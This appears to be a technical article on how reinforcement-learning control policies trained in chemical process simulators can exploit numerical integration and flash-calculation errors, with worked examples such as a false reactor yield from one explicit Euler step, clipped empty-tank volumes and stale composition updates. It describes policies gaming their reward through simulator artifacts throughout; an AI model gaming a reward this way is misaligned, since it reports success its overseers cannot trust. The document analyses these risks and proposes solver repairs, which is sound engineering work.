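# How trained control policies exploit solver and thermodynamic errors in process simulators

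## How a process simulator becomes a training environment

A dynamic process simulator is software that computes how the flows, temperatures, pressures and compositions in a plant change over time. Chemical companies use such simulators to train human operators for start-ups, shutdowns and abnormal conditions. Researchers also use them to train automatic controllers by reinforcement learning. A program tries control actions in the simulator, receives a numerical reward for each result, and adjusts itself to raise the total reward over a simulated run, called an episode. This training produces a policy, a rule that maps plant measurements to control actions.

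Policies are trained in a simulator because an untrained policy constantly takes bad actions, which a plant in production cannot tolerate. Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2022) note in *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* that a simulator can also vary the weather or the feed composition at will, which a working plant cannot. They report that policies trained this way had already guided a real methanol distillation column that Mitsui Chemicals keeps for training its operators.

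A policy trained in a process simulator learns from computed values, some of which are wrong. An artifact is simulator behaviour that the real plant would not show, caused by the numerical method or an invalid property value. An exploit is policy behaviour whose reward depends on an artifact. Both arise in the calculation the simulator runs between one control action and the next.

### One control interval of a separator

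A flash drum is a vessel in which a heated liquid mixture partly boils, so that vapour leaves at the top and liquid at the bottom. In this example the mixture is methanol and water, and the policy acts at fixed intervals. At the start of each interval, the policy reads the measurements and chooses a setting, such as the heat supplied to the drum or the opening of a valve, and the simulator holds that setting until the interval ends. The interval is five minutes in the distillation experiments in *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control using Neural ODE Replicas of Dynamic Simulators* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka). It is 25 seconds in the stirred-reactor example in *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024), an open-source set of simulated processes for reinforcement learning, where 60 steps cover 25 minutes.

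The integrator, the algorithm that advances the simulated state through time, then takes over. It tracks how much of each component the drum holds, nᵢ, and the total internal energy U:

dnᵢ/dt = F zᵢ − Fₗ xᵢ − Fᵥ yᵢ

dU/dt = F h − Fₗ hₗ − Fᵥ hᵥ + Q

Here F, Fₗ and Fᵥ are the flows of feed, liquid product and vapour product; zᵢ, xᵢ and yᵢ are the mole fractions of component i in each stream; h, hₗ and hᵥ are the streams' enthalpies (heat contents per mole); and Q is the heat supplied. The integrator cannot solve these equations continuously, so it divides the interval into smaller steps and estimates the change over each one.

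The balances cannot be solved alone, because they contain xᵢ, yᵢ and the two product enthalpies, which depend on how the contents of the drum have split into liquid and vapour. The equations for this split have no time derivatives and must hold at every instant. Together with the balances, they form a differential-algebraic system. For the simplest class of these systems, called index one, *A Non-equilibrium Approach to Model Flash Dynamics with Interface Transport* (2019) explains that one can in principle solve the algebraic part as a function of the differential variables, substitute the result, and obtain ordinary differential equations. That function is exact in theory, but software approximates it with an iterative search that stops once the remaining error falls below a set tolerance. Some programs run the search inside each integration step, while others solve all the equations together,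 as *Dynamic Optimization of Thermodynamically Rigorous Models of Multiphase Flow* (2018) does with an implicit version of Euler's method.

The flash calculation finds how a mixture splits into phases, and *A Novel Perspective Process Simulation Framework Based on Automatic Differentiation* (2023) describes it as central to almost all process simulation. The textbook version starts from a known temperature and pressure. In a dynamic simulation of a closed vessel, the balances instead supply energy, volume and the amount of each component, and the flash must find the temperature and pressure as well as the split. Kumar and Rosen Esquivel (2025) describe the usual procedure in *A Fast and Robust Reformulation of the UVN-Flash Problem*. A stability test first checks whether introducing a trial second phase would raise the total entropy. If it would, the mixture splits, and the test result becomes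 the starting guess for a second calculation that finds the split with the highest entropy. For two components and two phases, this second calculation has four unknowns: the energy, the volume and the two component amounts of one phase.

For each trial split, the simulator obtains densities, enthalpies and K-values from the property package, a set of models and fitted parameters. (A component's K-value is its mole fraction in the vapour divided by its mole fraction in the liquid.) Kumar and Rosen Esquivel use the Peng–Robinson equation of state, a widely used formula relating pressure, temperature, volume and composition. The equation takes temperature as an input, but the balances give energy, so the conventional method needs another search inside the first to find the temperature that matches the energy. The purpose of their paper is to remove that inner search. A single control interval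 may therefore contain dozens of integration steps, each with one or more flash calculations, and each flash calculation may call the property package many times.

At the end of the interval, the simulator returns the new measurements and a reward. PC-Gym's standard reward is the negative of a weighted squared distance between the computed state and its target, with an optional penalty for abrupt control moves. Kubosawa and colleagues also rewarded their policy for keeping the top and bottom products pure. The real column has no continuous purity measurement, so purity is not one of the policy's inputs, and during training the reward is calculated from the simulator's purity value. An error in the simulated composition would therefore directly affect the reward, and no instrument on the plant would reveal it at the time.

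The learning algorithm controls the simulation through two commands, one that resets the process to its starting state and one that advances it by an interval. It supplies a setting and receives measurements and a reward, but no information about the integrators or flash calculations.

### The plant, the model equations and the computed solution

Three different things can answer the question of how well a policy performs. The plant gives one answer. The model equations, solved exactly, would give a second, since they leave things out and contain fitted numbers. The simulator gives a third, because it solves those equations only approximately. Robotics researchers usually compare the first and the last: Wong, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators*, define the sim-to-real gap as a policy's score in simulation minus the same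 policy's score in reality. For process simulators it pays to put the exact model in between:

computed reward − plant reward = (computed reward − exact model reward) + (exact model reward − plant reward)

Process simulators have two kinds of error, numerical error and model error. Numerical error occurs when the integrator's steps are too long to follow the equations, or when a flash calculation stops early or settles on a false phase split. A split can satisfy the equilibrium equations and still be false, because the model also requires it to be the stable one. Model error occurs when a property formula is used outside the temperatures, pressures and compositions to which it was fitted, so a calculated density can be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. Within model error, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process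 Systems Engineering*, distinguish uncertainty about the parameters of a known model structure from doubt about whether the structure describes reality.

The split is useful because an engineer can estimate the first bracket without touching the plant, by solving the same equations more accurately. Estimating the second requires measurements or a better model. The two brackets can also cancel. For example, a policy might earn 90 in the simulator and 90 on the plant, but 97 under an exact solution of the simulator's equations. The overall gap of zero would look like validation, even though each bracket contains an error of seven units, with opposite signs. Tightening the solver would then make the agreement worse. Engineers can unknowingly cause this by tuning model parameters against plant data while running a coarse solver.

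A simulator's average accuracy offers limited protection against exploitation. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contains a theorem that bounds any policy's loss of performance when the simulator's reward and dynamics are only approximately right. The bound depends on the largest error over all states and actions, so large errors in one region of pressure and composition loosen it for the whole simulator. Errors in the dynamics are measured by total variation, the greatest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For a deterministic simulator, such as a typical flash drum model, total variation reaches its maximum as soon as the predicted next state is off by any amount, so the theorem is sound but the bound provides little information.

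### Why optimization seeks out favourable error

Simulator errors do not cancel out in training, even if they are as likely to hurt a policy's score as to help it, because training keeps the policies with high scores. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect for business decisions. Suppose several options have the same true value, and an analyst scores each with an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each score is right on average, but the highest score tends to be too high because the option that wins is likely to be one whose error was favourable.

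The size of the effect follows from the distribution of a maximum. For n candidates the winner's expected error is

n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution; *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula. With three candidates the result is 0.85 standard deviations and with ten it is 1.54, according to the Smith and Winkler table that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. With 100 it is about 2.5. If the scoring error of a policy has a standard deviation of four reward units, the best of 100 equally good policies will look about ten units better than it is.

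These numbers depend on the normal distribution, but Ben-Haim's proof of the general result requires only that scores be right on average. Let W be the option with the highest score and B the option that is truly best. B's true value is at least W's, and W's score is at least B's, so W is overestimated by at least as much as B. B's overestimate averages zero because B is defined by its true value, not its score.

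*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) extends the argument to policies trained in simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters, and calls the result simulation optimization bias. The best score a policy can reach on a finite sample of simulators exceeds, on average, the best score any policy could reach across the full range of parameters. Errors in the parameters produce this bias even when they average to zero, and the bias shrinks as the sample grows. But if all the sampled process simulators share one integrator and one flash routine, a fault in either can appear in every sample, and sampling more simulators will not remove it.

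The figure of 2.5 rests on assumptions that training breaks in both directions. Successive policies in a training run resemble one another and visit similar states, so their errors move together, and Smith and Winkler note that positive correlation reduces the expected disappointment. Real differences in quality reduce it too, because the truly best option then wins more often. (Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced their published numbers for that case and left the direction of the effect standing.)

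Repeatability has the opposite effect, and probably a stronger one. The curse describes luck, so scoring the winner again with fresh errors removes its advantage. A deterministic simulator, however, returns the same wrong answer for the same state and action, so re-running the policy reproduces the false score. Worse, reinforcement learning makes actions more probable when high reward follows them, so one accidental encounter with an artifact leads to more, and later updates can refine the behaviour that produces it. Selection among random errors therefore explains why the errors in a winning policy tend to be favourable, but it does not limit how much reward a policy can gain from an error it has learned to reproduce.

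### Three conditions for an exploit

An artifact can exist in a simulator for years without affecting any policy. It becomes an exploit only if it meets three conditions. To illustrate them, suppose the flash calculation for the methanol drum has a fault that, in a narrow band of pressures, returns a vapour richer in methanol than the model equations allow. Suppose also that the reward increases with vapour purity and decreases with heat use.

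The policy must be able to reach the artifact. Limits on valves and heaters, the starting states and the amount of random exploration determine whether the drum ever enters the band. PC-Gym's reactor example allows coolant temperatures only between 295 and 302 kelvin, which rules out many extreme states. Ordinary training can still encounter rare faults. Bloor and colleagues trained each PC-Gym policy for 50,000 control steps. If each step needed 20 flash calculations and one calculation in 10,000 went wrong, the policy would encounter about 100 wrong results.

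The artifact must also raise the total reward over the episode, because a gain in one interval doesn't help if reaching it loses more reward than it adds. A tracking reward of the PC-Gym kind cannot exceed zero, so an artifact can contribute at most the tracking error that would have remained under a policy that didn't exploit it. A reward based on profit has no such built-in limit. In the drum, the false purity raises the reward in every interval that the policy holds the pressure inside the band, and it also saves heat.

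Finally, the fault may go unnoticed. A solver's failure report, a warning that a property is outside its fitted range, or an engineer who reads the pressure trace could each expose it, but only if the signal stops the episode or reaches someone, rather than sitting in a log file that nobody opens. Some sensible checks also miss the fault. For example, the mass balance closes perfectly because the integrator removes from the drum exactly the methanol that the false vapour carries away.

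### How much direct evidence exists

There is no known case in the literature in which researchers proved that a dynamic process-control policy exploits a solver artifact. The risk is still worth taking seriously because of the selection argument, known faults in the numerical methods, and comparable behaviour in robot simulators.

Few experiments could have revealed an exploit if one existed. PC-Gym scores its policies in the same environment that trained them, against a benchmark controller whose "perfect" model matches the simulator rather than a real plant. Kubosawa and colleagues had limited access to a real column, so in their later comparison they ran the rival controller on the plant and tested the reinforcement-learning policy only in the simulator. In the earlier work, trained policies did guide the column, but one of them continually corrected the planned settings to close the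 gap between prediction and plant. This correction is sensible engineering, but it could also have compensated for a modest simulator error, whatever its source, as if it were an ordinary disturbance.

Computing time is another obstacle. Van Kalmthout, Midgley and Franke (2022), in *Synthesis of separation processes with reinforcement learning*, connected a learning algorithm to Aspen Plus, a commercial simulator with a full property package, to design a sequence of distillation columns. This took 190 hours, even though the task did not involve controlling a process over time, and the team found the software unsuitable for running in parallel. Researchers who want thousands of episodes therefore have good reason to choose small models. In PC-Gym, the reactor model has two differential equations and the extraction column model has ten. Both use simple formulas where a commercial simulator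 would call a flash routine, so experiments on them cannot show what a policy does with a faulty flash.

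## Errors made by the time integrator

A model without a flash routine can still return wrong answers, because even one as simple as PC-Gym's two-equation reactor needs an integrator. Numerical analysts understand integration errors well, and engineers usually keep them small by choosing a time step that works for normal operation. But a policy in training leaves normal operation and may settle on the conditions where the error raises its reward the most.

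### Explicit and implicit Euler

Write the plant's balances as dy/dt = f(y, u), where y holds the amounts and energies and u is the policy's setting. Over a step of length h, the exact solution follows the Taylor series

y(t + h) = y(t) + h y′(t) + ½h² y″(t) + …

Explicit Euler keeps the first two terms. It computes the rate of change at the start of the step and holds it constant to the end:

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + h f(yₙ, u)

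Implicit Euler uses the rate at the end of the step:

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + h f(yₙ₊₁, u)

In an implicit method, the unknown yₙ₊₁ appears on both sides of the update formula, so the simulator must solve an equation at every step, usually by Newton's method. An implicit step therefore takes several times as much computation as an explicit one.

The local error is the computed value minus the exact value after a single step that starts from the correct value. It is about −½h²y″ for explicit Euler and +½h²y″ for implicit Euler. If a component is decaying exponentially, explicit Euler therefore removes too much of it and implicit Euler too little. Neither method is safe for every reward, because a policy could earn false reward from having too much of one component or too little of another.

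A run of length T takes T/h steps, so local errors of size h² add up to a global error proportional to h. IMAG Wiki's *JSim ODE Solver Algorithms* gives the same first-order rule for the Euler option in JSim, a modelling program. The textbook bound for explicit Euler is

|global error| ≤ (hM / 2L)(e^(LT) − 1)

where M is the largest value of |y″| along the run and L measures how strongly f responds to a change in the state. M depends on the path the plant takes, and the policy chooses that path. The lecture notes *Numerical Integration of Ordinary Differential Equations (ODEs)* make the practical point that accuracy depends on how rapidly the rates vary and on any sharp nonlinearities, so a given precision is hard to guarantee. An engineer who finds a ten-second step adequate for steady running has tested it only for steady running.

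### Stability and stiffness

Errors can also grow from one step to the next. A disturbance that decays as dy/dt = −λy has a time constant of 1/λ. Explicit Euler with step length h multiplies the disturbance by 1 − hλ at each step, while the exact factor is e^(−hλ). If the step is between one and two time constants long, the computed disturbance changes sign at every step as it shrinks, and if the step is longer than two time constants, it grows without limit. Implicit Euler multiplies by 1/(1 + hλ), which always lies between zero and one, so the computed disturbance decays at any step length.

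This difference matters because plants combine fast and slow behaviour, a property called stiffness. Suppose a compressor's pressure settles with a time constant of 0.1 seconds, while the compositions in a distillation column take hours to settle. Explicit Euler needs steps shorter than 0.2 seconds even after the pressure has settled, so a five-hour run takes more than 90,000 steps. Implicit Euler could take 30-second steps and finish in 600. For HYSYS Dynamics, a widely used commercial simulator, AspenTech's *Nothing Stays the Same for Long* (2019) recommends small steps for fast equipment such as compressors and larger ones for slow equipment such as distillation columns, which leaves the choice unclear for a plant that has both.

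A stable answer can still be badly wrong. With a step of ten time constants, implicit Euler leaves 9% of a disturbance after one step, where the exact solution leaves 0.005%. The method can even stabilize a process that is unstable in reality. In a reactor close to thermal runaway, a small temperature deviation grows as dy/dt = +μy, and implicit Euler multiplies it by 1/(1 − hμ). At hμ = 3, the computed deviation halves and changes sign at each step, while the exact one grows twentyfold. A policy trained with such a step could hold the reactor at a profitable but unstable temperature and never see it run away. (This is a constructed, linear example. In a full reactor model, the equation solver might find a different solution.)

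### Fixed and adaptive steps

A fixed-step integrator uses the same h throughout. As Engee, a modelling environment, explains in its documentation, the fastest part of a run then dictates the step for all of it. An adaptive integrator estimates its own error as it goes. It computes each step with two formulas of different accuracy, takes the difference eᵢ as the estimated local error in state i, and typically accepts the step only if

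|eᵢ| ≤ atol + rtol |yᵢ|

for every state. Otherwise it tries again with a shorter step. Where the error is well below the limit, it lengthens the next one.

The relative tolerance, rtol, sets the allowed error as a fraction of the value. The absolute tolerance, atol, takes over when the value is close to zero. 20-sim's *Runge Kutta Dormand Prince 8* gives a default of 10⁻⁶ for both tolerances in that adaptive method, applied to every state. That is strict for a mole fraction near one, but for an impurity at one part per million it allows an error as large as the impurity itself. A reward for removing the last traces of the impurity could then depend on digits that the integrator does not control. Setting a smaller absolute tolerance for that component fixes this. Both tolerances apply to one step at a time, so small errors in the same direction can add up to a large one over many steps.

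Some simulators choose the time step by a simpler rule. Thermo-Calc's *About Dynamic Time Stepping* describes a metallurgical process simulator that makes each step as long as possible, subject mainly to a limit on the temperature change in each zone. This rule works well when cold material enters a hot vessel. It could miss a reaction that releases little heat, because the composition can change greatly while the temperature hardly changes.

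### What process simulators use

Simple fixed-step methods are still in commercial use. Hietala, Mäenpää and colleagues (2025), in *Sim Dynamic Simulations*, the manual for Metso's HSC Sim, explain that the program uses explicit Euler for its tanks, the units that store mass and energy. They consider it fast and accurate enough for most industrial applications. The user sets the time step. For reactions with rate equations, the program divides each time step into sub-steps and applies Euler's method, Heun's method or a Runge–Kutta method. (The last two evaluate the rate several times per step to reduce the error.)

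Accurate sub-steps don't remove every error of the main step. HSC Sim treats a reaction as an isolated system, which exchanges no mass or energy with its tank until the calculation finishes. Even if feed enters and product leaves while the reaction runs, the program handles these events one after another. HSC Sim also has a mass multiplier, a setting that scales the mass in a tank by a chosen factor at each step. A factor of 0.99 leaves 55% of the mass after an hour of one-minute steps, but only 30% with half-minute steps. A shorter step would therefore change the model as well as the accuracy of its solution.

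SysCAD, another process simulator, offers more integration options. Its *Solver Methodology* page lists Euler and second- and fourth-order Runge–Kutta methods, with fixed or variable steps, and an "In-Line" mode that takes parts of the network out of the main integration to reduce stiffness. Build 138 and earlier allow only fixed steps, according to the *Solver Setting* page for those versions. According to the current *Solver Setting* page, longer steps run faster but are generally less accurate, and the longest usable step depends on flow rates, unit volumes and the timing of events. A policy that controls flows and triggers events can therefore make a previously adequate step too long.

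A copy of the HYSYS Dynamics manual on the document-sharing site Scribd describes an implicit Euler integrator that solves the pressure-flow, energy and composition equations at different frequencies. AspenTech's introduction to the product mentions neither the implicit Euler method nor the different frequencies, so both are probable but unconfirmed.

### A yield that no reactor can reach

A constructed example shows how much a single step can distort a reward. In a batch reactor, A turns into B, the product, and B turns into waste C. Both reactions have the same rate constant k at every temperature:

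dA/dt = −kA,  dB/dt = kA − kB,  dC/dt = kB

Heating raises k, but it speeds up both reactions equally, so the result depends only on the accumulated reaction time θ, the integral of k over time. Starting from one unit of pure A, the exact solution is A = e^(−θ) and B = θe^(−θ). B peaks at θ = 1, so no temperature path can yield more B than 1/e, or 36.8%.

Now suppose the integrator covers this reaction in one step with kh = 1. Explicit Euler applies the initial rates throughout. All the A is consumed, and none of the new B reacts further because there was no B at the start. Implicit Euler gives A = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and B = 0.5/(1 + 1) = 0.25. The Runge–Kutta methods that SysCAD offers give other answers:

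| Method, one step with kh = 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% |
| Explicit Euler | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Implicit Euler | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Second-order Runge–Kutta | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta | 37.5% | 33.3% | 29.2% |

Every row adds up to 100%, so a check on total mass would pass them all.

A policy trained with explicit Euler can obtain the false yield by heating the reactor for one step and then quenching it, which stops the reaction before the next step can turn B into C. Training can approach kh = 1 gradually because one explicit step gives a yield equal to kh, so each small increase in temperature raises the reward. The false yield exceeds the true maximum once kh passes 0.368, and it reaches 100% at kh = 1. The amount of A becomes negative only above kh = 1, so no negative amount reveals the error before then.

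Shorter steps help only if the integrator takes several of them for each action. With ten steps at one held temperature, the best yield without negative amounts falls to 38.7%. If the engineer shortens the control interval along with the step, the policy can still raise kh to one by heating the reactor more. With a typical activation energy of 80 kilojoules per mole, the rate constant k doubles between 350 and 359 kelvin, so nine extra kelvin would offset halving the step unless the temperature limits or the reactor's slow heating prevented it.

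Implicit Euler removes this exploit because its computed yield of B stays below 36.8% for any sequence of temperatures. The highest computed yield is 25% in one step and 35% in ten, so the integrator's error still rewards the policy for heating slowly, although heating speed doesn't affect the yield in the real reactor.

An adaptive method removes most of the error in both directions. If it compared the explicit Euler and second-order results in the table, it would reject the step because they differ by 100 percentage points in B. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, that pair would need roughly a thousand steps to reach the peak. A fifth-order pair would need about ten, each with several rate evaluations.

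### Product from an empty tank

Integrators also make errors when the equations change partway through a step. Suppose a tank holds 1 cubic metre of liquid and a pump removes 0.6 cubic metres a minute. The tank runs dry after 100 seconds. With a two-minute step, the simulator moves 1.2 cubic metres to the product and calculates a remaining volume of −0.2 cubic metres. Many programmers would clip the negative volume to zero, which leaves the simulation with 0.2 cubic metres more liquid than it started with.

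A policy could do much better than that by keeping the tank almost empty. Suppose 0.01 cubic metres flows in during each step, and the simulator runs the pump whenever the tank contains liquid at the start of a step. The tank collects 0.01 cubic metres during one step. During the next, the pump delivers 1.2 cubic metres, and clipping resets the level to zero. Over an hour, this cycle turns 0.3 cubic metres of feed into 18 cubic metres of product. Unlike the false reaction yield, this error violates the mass balance. SysCAD audits the mass and energy balances at each dynamic step, and a similar check around the tank would catch the error.

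An overfull tank can cause a similar error. Hietala and colleagues list four ways HSC Sim can handle overflow, and the default is to move the excess out at the end of the calculation round. A tank may therefore briefly hold more than its volume. If the program calculates the reactions before it removes the overflow, the policy uses a larger reactor than the plant has.

In the manual's example, water enters a 100-cubic-metre salt-dissolving reactor at 200 cubic metres an hour until the reactor is 90% full. HSC Sim checks such conditions once per calculation step, so the flow can stop late. With an assumed step of five minutes, 16.7 cubic metres enter between checks. A volume just below 90 cubic metres at one check would therefore exceed 106 at the next, which is more than the reactor holds.

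The general fix is event location, in which the integrator tracks a quantity that crosses zero when the event occurs, such as the volume left in the tank. If the sign changes during a step, a root finder locates the crossing, in this case at 100 seconds, and the integrator restarts there with the equations for an empty tank. CATIA's *Dymosim Integrators* lists several adaptive methods with a root finder, including DASSL and Radau, which are designed for stiff systems. Event location can still miss a condition that arises and disappears within one step, such as a brief pressure peak, because the sign is the same at both ends of the step. Setting a maximum step length reduces that risk.

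A more accurate integration formula does not fix the error caused by a switch partway through a time step. Runge–Kutta methods evaluate trial points inside the step, and some of these may lie beyond the switch, where different equations apply. For models with if-then-else logic, isee systems' *Choosing the appropriate integration method and DT* recommends Euler's method instead.

For the tank alone, another repair is to limit the outflow in each step to the liquid available, which restores the mass balance and adds almost no computing time. However, it spreads the last cubic metre over the full two minutes, and so hides the 20 seconds in which the pump would have run dry.

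### Values that are out of date

When a simulator updates some values less often than others, the policy may receive a reward for a condition that no longer holds. Suppose the methanol drum's simulator updates flows every half-second and compositions every five seconds, and the reward multiplies the current vapour flow by the latest computed purity. The policy acts once a second. After an update shows 99% methanol, it raises the heat and opens the vapour valve. The true purity falls steadily to 94% over the next five seconds, averaging 96.5%, but the reward counts all of the vapour as 99% pure. When the new value appears, the policy closes the valve and waits for the purity to recover.

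During continuous operation, the delay would overstate purity when it was falling and understate it when it was rising, and the two errors would largely cancel. The policy gains by selling only while the error is in its favour, which requires it to act more often than the slowest update. With the five-minute control interval that Kubosawa and colleagues used for distillation, each action would span 60 of these composition updates, so the policy would have little opportunity to time its sales this way.

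The most thorough fix is to update everything at every step. In this example, composition calculations would run ten times as often. If they had taken 60% of the computing time, each run would take 6.4 times as long. Allowing the policy to act only when the composition is updated adds no computing time, but it limits how quickly the policy can respond to a disturbance.

Delays can also affect controllers and safety systems. SysCAD normally evaluates controllers near the end of each step and prepares their outputs for the next. If a protective shutdown works this way, the policy can earn reward from a dangerous condition before the shutdown takes effect. In a master's thesis on offshore safety systems, Outomuro reports that industry requires certain high-pressure protection valves to close in about two seconds. With a ten-second step, the simulated valve could respond several seconds too late,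 and the policy would keep earning reward that the real valve would have cut off.

### Switching as fast as the integrator steps

A policy that reverses its action at every step can produce effects beyond the equipment's physical range. For example, a vessel's temperature might follow a heater setting with a time constant of 40 seconds. The policy can choose settings from 340 to 360 kelvin, and the integrator uses explicit Euler with 60-second steps. These steps are shorter than the stability limit of 80 seconds, so the simulated temperature settles correctly when the setting is constant.

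If the policy instead alternates between 340 and 360 kelvin at every step, each step overshoots the new setting and the next reversal adds to the overshoot. The computed temperature eventually swings between 320 and 380 kelvin, beyond both settings. For a step of x time constants, explicit Euler multiplies the range of the settings by x/(2 − x), which is three here. An exact solution would swing by only about 6 kelvin either side of 350, and implicit Euler by about 4.

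The false temperature swing can benefit the policy because reaction rates rise steeply with temperature. With the activation energy of 80 kilojoules per mole used earlier, a reaction that alternates between 320 and 380 kelvin runs on average 4.4 times as fast as at 350 kelvin. The hottest constant setting gives 2.1 times the rate at 350 kelvin. In the plant, rapid switching would raise the average rate by just a few percent and wear out the heater controls. Simulated creatures in artificial life research have similarly learned to twitch.

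A penalty for abrupt control moves, such as PC-Gym's optional one, reduces the reward for this behaviour but does not remove the false temperatures. Removing them requires an integrator that takes several steps between actions or uses an adaptive method. A realistic limit on how fast the heater can change also helps and adds little computing time.

### What the repairs cost in training

Small fixed steps are the simplest remedy and often the slowest. Outomuro used steps of 0.01 seconds in HYSYS to simulate emergency depressurization of oil and gas facilities, so each 15-minute run took 90,000 steps. PC-Gym's reactor experiments used 50,000 control steps of 25 seconds each. With integration steps of 0.01 seconds, the same amount of training would take 125 million steps. If each took a millisecond to compute, training would last 35 hours, compared with 21 minutes for one-second steps. A simulator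 with a full property package would probably need far longer per step.

Adaptive stiff methods save many of those steps, but training reduces this advantage because each new action changes the equations abruptly. Multistep methods such as DASSL use several past steps to predict the next, and that history no longer applies after an abrupt change. NI's *Recommendations for Choosing a Solver (Control Design and Simulation Module)* explains that a solver must reinitialize at every reset or discontinuity, so a single-step method may be more efficient when these are frequent. Training adds a restart for every new action, 50,000 in the PC-Gym case, on top of those caused by tanks running dry or valves tripping. Radau, a single-step stiff method, doesn't rely on past steps, but each of its steps requires more computation.

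Adaptive integrators can also slow training when many simulators run in parallel. An adaptive integrator takes more steps when the process changes violently, and an untrained policy often causes such changes. If the learning algorithm waits for every simulator before each update, the slowest run delays all the others. An engineer can cap the number of steps, but some integrations will then abort, and the engineer must choose what reward to assign to those runs.

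## Flash calculations that fail or reach a false solution

Even a perfect integrator gives wrong results if the flash calculation supplies the wrong phase split. Shortening the time step may not help, because the flash can converge to the same false solution at any step length.

### From K-values to a phase split

At equilibrium, each component has the same fugacity in the liquid and in the vapour. (Fugacity is a corrected partial pressure that measures a component's tendency to leave a phase.) Whitson and Michelsen (1989), in *The Negative Flash*, set out the usual calculation for a known temperature and pressure. If the feed has mole fractions zᵢ and a fraction β of it becomes vapour, the conditions are

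fᵢ(liquid) = fᵢ(vapour)

zᵢ = βyᵢ + (1 − β)xᵢ

Σxᵢ = Σyᵢ = 1

Substituting yᵢ = Kᵢxᵢ turns the last two lines into the Rachford–Rice equation, which has β as its only unknown:

h(β) = Σ zᵢ(Kᵢ − 1) / [1 + β(Kᵢ − 1)] = 0

The function h falls steadily as β rises from zero to one, so this equation is easy to solve. The difficulty is that the K-values depend on the compositions, which are not yet known. Successive substitution gets around this by repetition:

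1. Estimate the K-values.
2. Solve the Rachford–Rice equation for β.
3. Compute xᵢ = zᵢ / [1 + β(Kᵢ − 1)] and yᵢ = Kᵢxᵢ.
4. Obtain the fugacities of both phases from the property package.
5. Stop if they agree within the tolerance. Otherwise multiply each K-value by fᵢ(liquid)/fᵢ(vapour) and return to step 2.

The first estimate often comes from Wilson's formula, which needs only the temperature, the pressure and three constants for each component. The formula ignores composition, and *flash basic*, from the documentation of the Python library Chemicals, gives its upper pressure limit as 3.5 megapascals (35 bar).

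For a feed with equal amounts of a light and a heavy component, with K-values of 2 and 0.5 respectively, the Rachford–Rice equation becomes 0.5/(1 + β) = 0.25/(1 − 0.5β), where β is the fraction of the feed that vaporises. The solution is β = 0.5. The vapour contains 66.7% of the light component and the liquid 33.3%.

The balances in a dynamic simulation supply energy and volume, so this ordinary flash often runs inside a larger search. According to the *Flash Calculations Guide* for NeqSim, an open-source thermodynamics library, its energy–volume flash adjusts temperature and pressure in an outer loop and runs an ordinary flash at each trial. Any fault in the ordinary flash can therefore affect the dynamic simulation.

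### Slow convergence

Close to the solution, each pass of successive substitution multiplies the remaining error by a nearly constant factor. Whitson and Michelsen show that this factor approaches one near a critical point, where vapour and liquid become identical. Reducing the error a millionfold takes twenty passes with a factor of 0.5 and almost 1,400 with a factor of 0.99.

Slow convergence also makes the stopping test less reliable. The fugacity mismatch in step 5 equals the next relative correction to the K-values, and at a factor of 0.99 that correction is only 1% of the remaining error. The K-values can therefore still be off by one part in 10,000 when the mismatch is one part in a million.

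That error is still small, but a limit on the number of passes can leave a much larger one. If each pass multiplies the error by 0.99, 37% of the initial error remains after 100 passes. Suppose a simulator starts each flash from the previous step's K-values and accepts the unfinished result. The K-values then lag behind the conditions in the drum, so the computed vapour flow is too high during cooling and too low during heating. A policy rewarded for vapour could gain from sudden cuts in heating, much as it could when the simulator updates compositions too rarely. This example is hypothetical and applies mainly near critical points.

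### Two identical phases

The trivial solution gives both phases the feed composition, so every K-value is one. It satisfies all the conditions above. The fugacities agree because the two phases are identical, and the material balance holds for any vapour fraction β. The Rachford–Rice equation reduces to 0 = 0 and cannot determine β, so the reported value is left over from earlier iterations.

How often this happens depends on the starting values and the method. For a master's thesis at the University of Calgary, *Convergence behaviour of single stage flash calculations*, Rijkers (1985) ran about 50,000 independent flashes on four mixtures, varying the temperature, pressure and starting K-values. Rijkers used conventional successive substitution on all four mixtures and also used an accelerated version on one. At low pressure, starting values from Raoult's law (a component's vapour pressure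 divided by the total pressure) readily led to the correct solution. Above the mixture's critical pressure, the conventional method occasionally reached the trivial solution from those values, but the accelerated method never did.

Rijkers also compared the speed of three related first-order methods and Newton's method inside the two-phase region of a seven-component mixture. The accelerated methods were the most efficient. Newton's method sometimes failed or returned the trivial solution in the critical region. Poor starting values also caused convergence problems, and some runs oscillated between the correct solution and the trivial one. If a simulator stops an oscillating run after a fixed number of iterations, which of the two solutions it reports depends on the last iteration.

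These results are reassuring for a single flash with good starting values. They are less informative about training, because Rijkers's flashes were independent, while a dynamic simulation passes the result of one flash to the next.

*Modelling of a Dynamic Multiphase Flash* (Thery, Llovell and colleagues, 2004) shows that a dynamic simulation can preserve a false solution. The paper simulates boiling mixtures of water, ethanol and cyclohexane, which can form a vapour and two separate liquids. Where only one liquid existed, the model usually converged to two liquids with identical compositions. This trivial solution was harmless at first, because together the two copies behaved like the single real liquid. But the solver kept it after the mixture had moved into the region where the liquid really splits. A run that started with two distinct liquids calculated them correctly.

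The same temperature, pressure and composition can therefore give different answers depending on the path the simulation took, and in training the policy's actions determine that path. The trivial solution usually reduces the reward of a policy trained to separate components. In the worked example, it would lower the vapour's purity from 66.7% to 50%.

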